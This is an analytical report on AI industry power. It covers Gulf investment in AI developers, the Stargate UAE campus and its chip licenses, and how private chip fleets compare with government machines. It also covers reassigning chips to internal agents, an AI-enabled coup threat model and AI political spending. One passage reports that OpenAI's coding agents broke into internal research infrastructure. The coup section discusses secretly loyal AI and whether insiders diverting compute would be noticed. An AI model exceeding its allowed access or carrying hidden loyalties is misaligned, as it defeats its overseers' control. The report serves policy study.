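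MGX's fund also includes money from other regional funds and from global investors, who expect a return. Sheikh Tahnoon could probably steer MGX toward one AI developer over another, but using the fund openly for political ends would breach his obligations to its investors.

### Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). (Hancock gives $30 billion for the entire campus, but that would be implausibly cheap, since Abilene cost at least as much for 1.2 gigawatts.)

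Under the 2025 announcement, G42 builds the site and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. As at Abilene, OpenAI uses buildings owned by someone else, but here the landlord belongs to a government's inner circle.

The finished campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full load. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) compares its demand to a quarter of the UAE's current electricity use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by early December 2026. Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned campus. A complete building may still lack some of its chips, so its completion is better evidence of construction than of working computers.

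### What the chip licenses require

American law requires a license to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department's export control bureau monitors compliance, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.

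The department did not publish the detailed conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 may rent the chips to anyone it likes or what happens if it breaks a rule. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing the conditions as part of a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf.

G42's own license, which covers 35,000 chips, would fill little more than a third of the first 200 megawatts. Abilene's computers draw about 2 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate G42's chips would need around 72 megawatts. The remaining chips have to come from later approvals or from American companies that bring them in under their own licenses. Microsoft received such licenses for its UAE data centers in September 2025. Press reports in May 2025 described a framework of up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American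 companies.

Reuters reports that the UAE promised in return to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, where MGX was already an announced equity investor. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the investment promise as a commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

That wording is open to interpretation. MGX and its partners bought Aligned, which had more than 5 gigawatts of American sites running or planned, and have committed another $5 billion to expand it. If all of that capacity counts, this purchase alone could match the whole Abu Dhabi campus. But buying an existing company adds computers to the United States only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have, and neither government has published how it counts such purchases.

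The first Nvidia shipment arrived in May 2026, Hancock reports, six months after the approval and a year after the announcement.

### Could Abu Dhabi take over the machines?

If the UAE's government wanted the chips for its own purposes, such as surveillance or a military model, its police could occupy the buildings in a day. OpenAI and Oracle could do little from abroad except lock the software and remove their model files. The US Commerce Department could not get the chips back, but it could revoke licenses, cut off spare parts and technical support, and refuse all later shipments.

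The threat to withhold further chips is strongest early on. With at most 4 percent of the campus equipped, Abu Dhabi would give up at least 96 percent of its plan by seizing the chips it has. Once the campus was full, it could use the chips for several years before they became outdated, and losing further shipments would hurt less. Selling the chips in batches therefore gives Washington much more control than approving the whole campus at once.

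An American executive hoping to escape oversight would gain little by moving to Abu Dhabi, because the license conditions would still apply to the chips there and the executive would need the tolerance of two governments instead of one.

### The argument inside Anthropic

OpenAI and xAI took Gulf money early and with little public hesitation. Anthropic at first refused it on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). When FTX's shares in the company came up for sale in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers.

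On July 20, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company was changing course and would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The message leaked to *Wired*. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and argued that without it the company would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.

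Amodei conceded that taking Gulf investment would enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He had earlier argued publicly that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

Amodei's case depended on separating money from hardware. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because a government with chips on its own soil could use them for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. According to the memo, as quoted by The American Bazaar, he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", which would make a ruler somewhat richer through dividends but give him no computers.

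Amodei also saw that the separation could fail, because an investor who may or may not join the next round has some soft power over a company that needs the money, and the largest sums might come with other requests. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions, and refusing if investors asked for anything else. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as a plain retreat from the company's principles.

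Six weeks later Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). QIA and MGX took part in the next two rounds, and MGX bought more shares in the listing.

The record since Amodei said Anthropic needed Gulf money suggests that the money was useful but replaceable. None of the ten investors that led or co-led the May 2026 round was from the Gulf, and MGX was one of 18 others listed as significant, according to GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that co-led the round. The Gulf funds' contributions are secret, but assuming they supplied a tenth of the $108 billion raised in the three private rounds, Anthropic would have had about $120 billion in October 2026 without them, instead of $131 billion.

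Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when investors had last valued the company at about $62 billion and nobody could count on a listing of that size. Even so, an $11 billion difference is far from losing the frontier. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private placement, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). It raised as much in that one week as Amodei's minimum for the whole Middle East. If all the private placement money went to the company, its cash after the listing was closer to $235 billion than to the $210 billion implied by the public sale alone.

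### How an investor could use its stake

Voting is the weakest way for Gulf investors to gain influence. MGX would have at most about 1 percent of Anthropic's general shareholder vote, too little to matter against the founders' majority. Outside investors cannot outvote those in control of OpenAI or SpaceX either.

No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat at any of the three. One reason is that a foreign state's fund invites a US national security review if it asks for a seat or for access to confidential technology. MGX did get a board seat and 15 percent of the shares at the company that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. TikTok is arguably more useful for political influence than a small holding in an AI developer, because its recommendations determine which videos Americans see.

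The older case of Uber suggests how a board seat can give an investor influence. PIF invested $3.5 billion in the company in 2016, and its governor joined the board. In a 2019 interview, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the Saudi state's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi a "mistake" and compared it to a fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He apologized soon afterward. There is no sign that anyone from PIF asked him to make the remarks. A chief executive may speak gently about a large shareholder without being asked, which makes this kind of influence hard to prove or rule out.

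Amodei worried about the influence investors gain when a company hopes for more of their money. That influence is strongest at OpenAI, which needs new funds every year. MGX had followed its first investment with five more by the spring of 2026. An investor could apply pressure by hesitating before the next round, without leaving a vote or letter as evidence. But MGX backs three rivals, so a quarrel with one of them would lower the value of its own shares. According to Semafor, its investment chief sees no conflict in backing all three because he considers OpenAI strongest with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics.

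Hosting data centers gives a government the most direct leverage over an AI firm. Abu Dhabi can cut the power to Stargate UAE, and it can offer or refuse land for the next gigawatt of capacity. Humain has also combined hosting with investment. It announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with xAI three months before investing $3 billion in the company.

### Has the money bought political influence?

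The chip licenses are the best evidence that Gulf investment has influenced American policy. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to the Gulf. Within four months of Trump's return, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and the new administration had agreed to the data center campus in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, two weeks before the campus was announced, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, disclosed that the Emirati fund MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. The New York Times traced both deals and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The White House denied any connection.

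If this was influence, it was aimed at the US government. A stake in OpenAI may have helped get the company's name onto the campus, but only the Commerce Department could approve the chips.

There is also substantial evidence that Gulf investment buys little technology or political influence. Phenomenal World (2026), an economics publication, says the Gulf funds financed Silicon Valley for years after the 2008 financial crisis and got little technology transfer in return. PIF and Mubadala put large sums into SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund in 2017 and shared in its losses when the office company WeWork collapsed. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* argues that the belief in sovereign wealth as political leverage is largely misguided. Gulf states had invested heavily in the United States and hosted American forces, but the Trump administration still helped draw them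 into a war with Iran. The center also argues that withdrawing their money in protest would hurt their own portfolios more than it would hurt Washington.

### What the Iran war did to the data centers

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

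In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. The base gives the campus some protection but also exposes it to attacks aimed at the base.

At $30 billion a gigawatt, the buildings and equipment for the first 200 megawatts cost about $6 billion. An Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. No cloud company can buy missile interceptors, so OpenAI and Oracle depend on the UAE's air defenses, which are backed by American ones.

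Officials began revising the plan soon after the attacks. An industry executive and another person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with extra protection. Four Reuters sources expected the project as a whole to become a network of sites across the country. Planners are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and east. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

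Spreading the campus across separate sites makes it harder to destroy but less useful for training one very large model. The sites could be much farther apart than the Memphis-area campuses that SpaceX had trouble linking.

### What the war did to the funds' spending

In March, at least three Gulf states were reviewing how their funds managed overseas investments, according to The Circuit's *Gulf states review sovereign wealth funds amid Iran conflict* (2026). DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) gave an early forecast that more of the money would stay at home.

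Gulf sovereign investment had not slowed by the summer. Fortune (2026), citing Global SWF's data, reported that the five biggest funds invested nearly $26 billion over about three months, a faster pace than their average for the previous five years. MGX and QIA joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in the middle of the war. Some of the funds were also showing more interest in China and other emerging markets. That interest is in tension with the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with Beijing, though investing in a Chinese factory would not break the promise.

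Deals often take months to negotiate, so some of that spending reflects decisions from before the war. Saudi Arabia, which was already running a budget deficit in 2025, shows faint signs of strain. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for its data centers, while keeping its target of more than 6 gigawatts. Humain might not need outside money for so small a part of its plan if it had PIF's full backing, but it may just want to share the risk.

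### Who depends on whom

Each side needs the other, but the Gulf states have fewer alternatives. Anthropic's listing drew orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Varghese's newspaper, so other buyers could have taken MGX's place the same day. Abu Dhabi has no comparable substitute for Nvidia's chips. Chinese chips, the main alternative, are weaker and scarcer, and buying them would break the bargain that gave it access to American ones.

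In the other direction, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, Varma notes in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, whereas no Gulf fund is known to have a director at an American frontier developer. Emirati ministries and banks may also rely on OpenAI's models once Stargate UAE is running. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to those models.

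OpenAI is the exception among the firms, because losing MGX would make its next funding round harder. It has not yet listed, it spends more than it earns, and the UAE is both a repeat investor and its host. If capital became scarce for everyone, as it might after a fall in AI shares, the Gulf funds would be among the few investors still able to put in $10 billion at a time, and they could ask for much more in return. The US government would still decide whether they got the chips.

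## Chips: how private fleets compare with governments' and how fast they can be reassigned

The 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington licensed to G42 have about twice the AI computing power of El Capitan, the supercomputer the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons. American AI firms have hundreds of thousands of chips each. They can reassign chips much more easily than buildings or power contracts, because only the software has to change.

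### The largest sites beside the largest government machines

Epoch AI compares different makes of chip by converting them to H100-equivalents. It takes the number of 8-bit calculations (a low-precision type common in AI) that a chip is rated to do per second and divides it by the H100's figure, about 1,979 trillion. The company rows below rely mainly on Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The government rows come from applying the same method to published chip counts.

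| Site | Chip owner | Power for computers (MW) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | About 700,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 946 | 1.5 million |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | About 1 million |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |
| El Capitan, California | US Energy Department | About 30 | About 44,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | EU and Germany | About 16 | About 24,000 |
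| Isambard-AI, England | University of Bristol, with government money | About 5 | About 5,400 |

Colossus 2 drew the most power in September 2026, but by November the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken it. That lead is well within the margin of error, since Epoch AI expects only about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 still has about twice New Carlisle's computing power, because its Nvidia chips do more calculations per watt than Amazon's Trainium chips.

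El Capitan cost about $600 million, roughly what Amazon now invests in a day. It was built for high-precision simulation, which H100-equivalents don't measure, so the table understates its value to a weapons laboratory. Governments may also have classified machines, though one that drew hundreds of megawatts would be hard to hide from satellites. The table has no Chinese state machine because China no longer submits its fastest machines to international rankings.

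Governments had a much larger share of this computing power a few years ago. In 2019, one of the largest machines in the world was Summit, which had nearly 28,000 Nvidia chips at a US national laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on a dataset of about 500 machines, which Epoch AI released with the paper. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. These shares are rough because the dataset probably covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing, but the shift toward companies is hardly in doubt.

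The computing power of the largest private site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Public procurement is much slower. The US government signed the contract for El Capitan in 2019 and inaugurated the machine in January 2025. If private growth continued at its current pace, a public machine that took three years to build would need 35 times the computing power of today's largest private site to match the largest one operating when it opened.

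### What governments are planning

In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, near Chicago. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of Abilene's capacity. Federal agencies may get much more capacity from Amazon, which said a month later that it would spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of computing that it would own and government customers would use.

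The EU wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If all five used Blackwell chips, they would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in total, fewer than Colossus 2. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, to roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents if Isambard-AI is the starting point.

China's targets are larger but hard to compare. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state program to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) in 2025. The target uses a higher-precision type of calculation than H100-equivalents do, and it covers company data centers and ordinary servers as well as state machines. Where the chips ended up is a better guide. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about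 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips.

### What the developers use their chips for

The capacity of a single site understates what a developer can use, because the largest developers spread their work over many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's total chip use in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
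| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 40 of the US government's El Capitan supercomputers. The five frontier labs, including OpenAI, together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, or about 30 percent of the world's AI computing. The rest went to other AI developers and to systems that do things such as recommend posts, generate images or study proteins, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

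In 2025 OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Epoch AI thinks most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models for release. Anthropic spent more than half of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. No comparable figures are public for 2026, but Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that serving customers probably takes a larger share now.

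At the end of 2025, then, OpenAI was using something like 870,000 H100-equivalents that no customer depended on.

### Why chips are easy to reassign

An AI chip does arithmetic on whatever model and data the software loads. In training, the chips adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. To serve customers, they run a copy of the finished model to process requests. When the firm runs AI agents for itself, the same copy on the same chips processes requests from the firm's own staff or programs.

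A firm can switch chips from training to serving in minutes to hours by stopping one job and loading another. Switching them from serving customers to serving the firm's own agents is simpler, because only the source of the requests changes.

Firms regularly reassign chips. When demand for OpenAI's image generator surged in spring 2025, the company moved chips from research to meet it, its president, Greg Brockman, said later. In July 2026 OpenAI's coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks and cut one class of chip allocation by 59 percent, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). Even a change of tenant at the Colossus data center took only about two months.

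There are limits to how quickly firms can reassign chips. Some older sites, such as Colossus 1, are poorly suited to training. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs adapting before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. Cloud companies also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own products, on machines the developers may be unable to reassign. Including or excluding those machines could change the fleet estimates by 10 to 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

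| | Research and training chips | Chips serving the developer's own customers | Chips running its model in a cloud company's products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns them | Usually a cloud company or the developer's parent | Usually a cloud company or the developer's parent | The cloud company |
| Who has a prior claim | The owner, for its fee | The owner, for its fee; customers, for the service | The cloud company's customers |
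| Who could stop a change of use | Executives and research staff | Executives and engineers; customers only by leaving or suing | The cloud company |
| How fast | Hours | Minutes to hours | Only with the cloud company's consent |

### From chips to agents

Here, an agent is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The number of agents a chip can run at once depends mainly on the model and the chip's age.

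Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replays real coding sessions to measure how many AI agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. Nvidia reports that on this test, one of its GB300 chips runs 57.5 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, while the older H200 runs 1.4.

The most capable models need far more computing per agent than DeepSeek does. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents. At 57.5 agents per chip, that is about 33 million chips. With the most capable models, the same chips would supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee with a 40-hour week, so that is equivalent to 33 million to 167 million agents, or one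 to five per chip.

If Abilene's 400,000 or so Nvidia chips performed like GB300s, they could run these numbers of agents:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Most capable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1 to 5 |
| Agents on all 400,000 chips | 23 million | 400,000 to 2 million |
| Full-time workers with the same hours | 97 million | 1.7 million to 8.4 million |
| Agents on a tenth of the chips | 2.3 million | 40,000 to 200,000 |

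The true numbers are probably lower, since many of Abilene's chips are likely the slightly older GB200. Counting by power would overstate them. NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would put 51 million DeepSeek agents at Abilene, more than twice the number in the table. But that rate is per megawatt a system draws during the test, while Abilene's 824 megawatts is the most its computers can draw, including equipment other than the chips.

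By this measure, governments are even further behind. JUPITER's chips are of the same generation as the H200, so at 1.4 agents per chip it could run about 34,000 DeepSeek agents. Abilene has about 40 times JUPITER's H100-equivalents but could run nearly 700 times as many of these agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro probably runs unusually poorly on older servers, and a smaller model would narrow the gap.

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The number of agents per H100-equivalent therefore rose by nearly 80 percent, so if two fleets have the same rated computing power, the one with newer chips can run many more agents.

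These figures compare only hours. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies. A hundred thousand agents are also much less useful than a hundred thousand employees if most of the agents' tasks must wait for the same experiment, approval or delivery.

### The argument about coups

Dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. It considers systems that are better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, hacking and other skills that help with seizing power. A head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could then use AI to do what previously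 took thousands of willing people.

They describe three ways this could happen. AI that replaces soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one leader. It could also be secretly loyal, perhaps because an AI company's chief executive had earlier AI systems build that loyalty into it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else, and use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a more conventional takeover.

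A stolen copy of an AI model is of limited use without chips to run it, while a large fleet of chips can run enough copies to form a whole workforce. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain, each working around the clock. It also expects senior figures to have considerable influence over how a company allocates its computing, so they could direct more of it to their own projects.

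Secret loyalties need much less diverted capacity, because a government that bought a compromised system would run it on its own machines. Open loyalty in an army depends mostly on who writes the rules for military AI. Chip counts would therefore not show the danger that a company with few chips could pose if its models were widely used.

Forethought published the argument in April 2025 and said it concerned AI far beyond what existed then. The gap has since narrowed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still works under human direction and is a long way from being able to design weapons or plan a coup better than the best human experts.

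Rival developers are another obstacle. If a few people at OpenAI diverted a tenth of its December 2025 fleet, they would have about 170,000 H100-equivalents, while the other four developers had 4.4 million. Defenders could also run agents. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher when one project is far ahead, but it expects such a lead to become more likely once AI speeds up AI research. A group with a much better model might then defeat rivals that have many more chips.

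Chips also don't supply physical force. Forethought points out that some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Insiders at an AI company attempting a coup would have to hack existing military robots, build their own or persuade armed people to help them. Hacking could be quick, but it can replace soldiers only if armed forces already depend on autonomous machines. Building weapons requires factories, which are slow to build and easy to see.

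### How long the money would last

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a firm could divert its chips from serving customers without quickly running out of money, even though that work pays for them.

If Anthropic stopped serving all its customers in December 2026, it would lose its entire revenue, about $1.3 billion a week. It would still owe its suppliers, mostly under minimum-payment contracts, and its bills would be the same as if it had only stopped growing. Its $210 billion in cash would cover those bills for about 94 weeks.

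Without revenue, OpenAI would run out of cash sooner. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly $1 billion a week. If it had $50 billion in cash and $20 billion a year in other costs (both assumptions, as the company publishes neither figure), the cash would last about 36 weeks, and less once its payments to Oracle rose.

Diverting a small share would cost much less. If Anthropic took a tenth of the chips that serve customers and lost a tenth of its revenue, it would lose about $130 million a week, less than it would earn in interest on its cash at 4 percent. Taking chips from research would not reduce revenue at first, but it would delay the next model. OpenAI had such a delay when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it raised another $11 billion a few months later. Google and Meta pay for their chips with advertising revenue, which does not depend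 on the AI lab's share of the chips.

The need to pay bills would not stop a firm from diverting its chips for a few weeks. It would matter more over a year, since the firm would have to explain falling revenue to investors or raise new money.

### Who would notice

If a firm reassigned chips from a service its customers use, those customers would notice first, because they would get slower answers or tighter usage limits within hours. They would have no way to tell the cause, since ordinary shortages already have the same effects. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* projects that demand will outgrow supply on current trends, especially for long agent tasks, so firms have little idle capacity to reassign instead.

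Chip owners such as Oracle would notice little unusual, except where they run the developer's model in their own products. A change there would need their cooperation.

Staff are in the best position to notice a large reassignment of chips, since a team that lost 59 percent of its allocation would want to know why. They also have influence, as OpenAI's employees showed when they threatened to leave in November 2023.

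Heavy internal use of AI is now normal, so a sudden jump in it would be less strange than in 2024. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its agents, and that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much output from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

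A large diversion of computing would still stand out because of its size. A tenth of Abilene's computing is worth about $4.8 million a day at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The News International reported in September that OpenAI's heaviest agent users each consumed a little over $7,000 worth of agent output a day, so the diverted computing would equal the consumption of nearly 700 such users. If their consumption kept doubling every month for three months, it would equal that of about 85. Ten people sharing that much computing would still be using far more than normal, which could be noticed as long as someone was checking and was free to report it.

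A four-week diversion might also end before anyone investigated, because courts and regulators usually take much longer than that to act. By the earlier estimates, a tenth of Abilene running the most capable models could supply between 13,000 and 65,000 working years of agents' time in those four weeks. Whether that is enough to do anything dangerous depends on how good the agents are and on how many steps have to wait for something to happen in the physical world. OpenAI expects research to advance more slowly than its usage figures suggest, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks, and planning a coup presumably does too.

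Staff may become a weaker check as well. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As such systems do more of the research, fewer employees will need chips for their own work, so fewer will notice when some are missing. Forethought therefore wants developers to share information about how they use their computing power and to adopt security controls that even senior executives cannot override.

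## Money already spent on politics

US law makes most election spending public. Political committees must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in the 2026 midterm elections, which decided control of both houses of Congress, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter, or $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend $79 million in about 50 minutes.

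### Who gave the money

Most of this money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists the network as having raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races.

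Four people gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Companies gave far less. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026).

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. By December 1, its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million on candidates (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and its Republican arm $7.9 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026).

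Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind this network, and had given nothing more by the end of June. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million in total by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. But the nonprofit passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs by September, and its other donors are secret. Anthropic's gift may well have helped the super PACs indirectly, by covering costs that those donors would otherwise have paid.

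Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's lead committee, and other employees gave about $2.4 million of theirs across the three committees.

Meta is the main firm to have set up political committees with company money. By June it had put $45 million into American Technology Excellence and $20 million into a committee for California, according to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Neither had spent anything by then. Smaller Meta committees worked on state races in Texas and Illinois. Meta and Google supplied most of the money for California Leads, which spent $17 million on California's legislative races.

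| Political money | $ million | Equivalent in the four firms' capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Leads | 17 | 11 minutes |
| Public First network, on candidates | 26 | 17 minutes |
| Leading the Future network, on candidates | 38 | 24 minutes |
| All AI super PACs, on congressional races | 79 | 50 minutes |
| Federal lobbying on AI, 2025 | 130 | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Gifts by AI companies and individuals to political groups | Over 180 | Nearly 2 hours |

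The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. The last figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and includes money that the groups had not spent.

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, estimates that the 2022 federal midterms cost about $8.9 billion. The AI super PACs' $79 million would have been 0.9 percent of that, and is probably a smaller share of the 2026 total. State races are much cheaper, and California Leads alone accounted for about an eighth of outside spending on California's legislative races.

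### Lobbying

The 2025 lobbying total of $130 million was a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic's spending almost tripled from a year earlier, and OpenAI's nearly doubled. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

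Lobbying money pays for people who draft proposals and meet officials, and the work continues between elections. It can also fail. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a tax bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. Leading the Future launched the following month.

### What the law allows

A person can give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, and the primary and general count as separate elections. Companies cannot give to federal candidates, but since two court decisions in 2010, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, both people and companies can give unlimited sums to super PACs.

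Foreign nationals can't spend on American elections at all, which rules out Gulf investors such as MGX. Federal contractors can't give to super PACs in federal races, though a parent company can sometimes give if a separate subsidiary holds the contracts. The contractor ban doesn't apply to executives using their own money or to state elections. In California, a donor can give a legislative candidate up to $5,900 per election, but independent spending has no cap (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*).

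FEC totals miss some of the money because nonprofits such as Public First Action and Build American AI, which is tied to Leading the Future, don't have to name their donors and can leave some ads out of their reports. They can run ads praising or attacking a candidate's record on AI, and if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit generally only has to report its total fundraising once a year, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), far more than its super PACs have reported.

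### Why a founder's own money is easier to use

| | A firm's cash | A founder's own money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it | The company | The founder |
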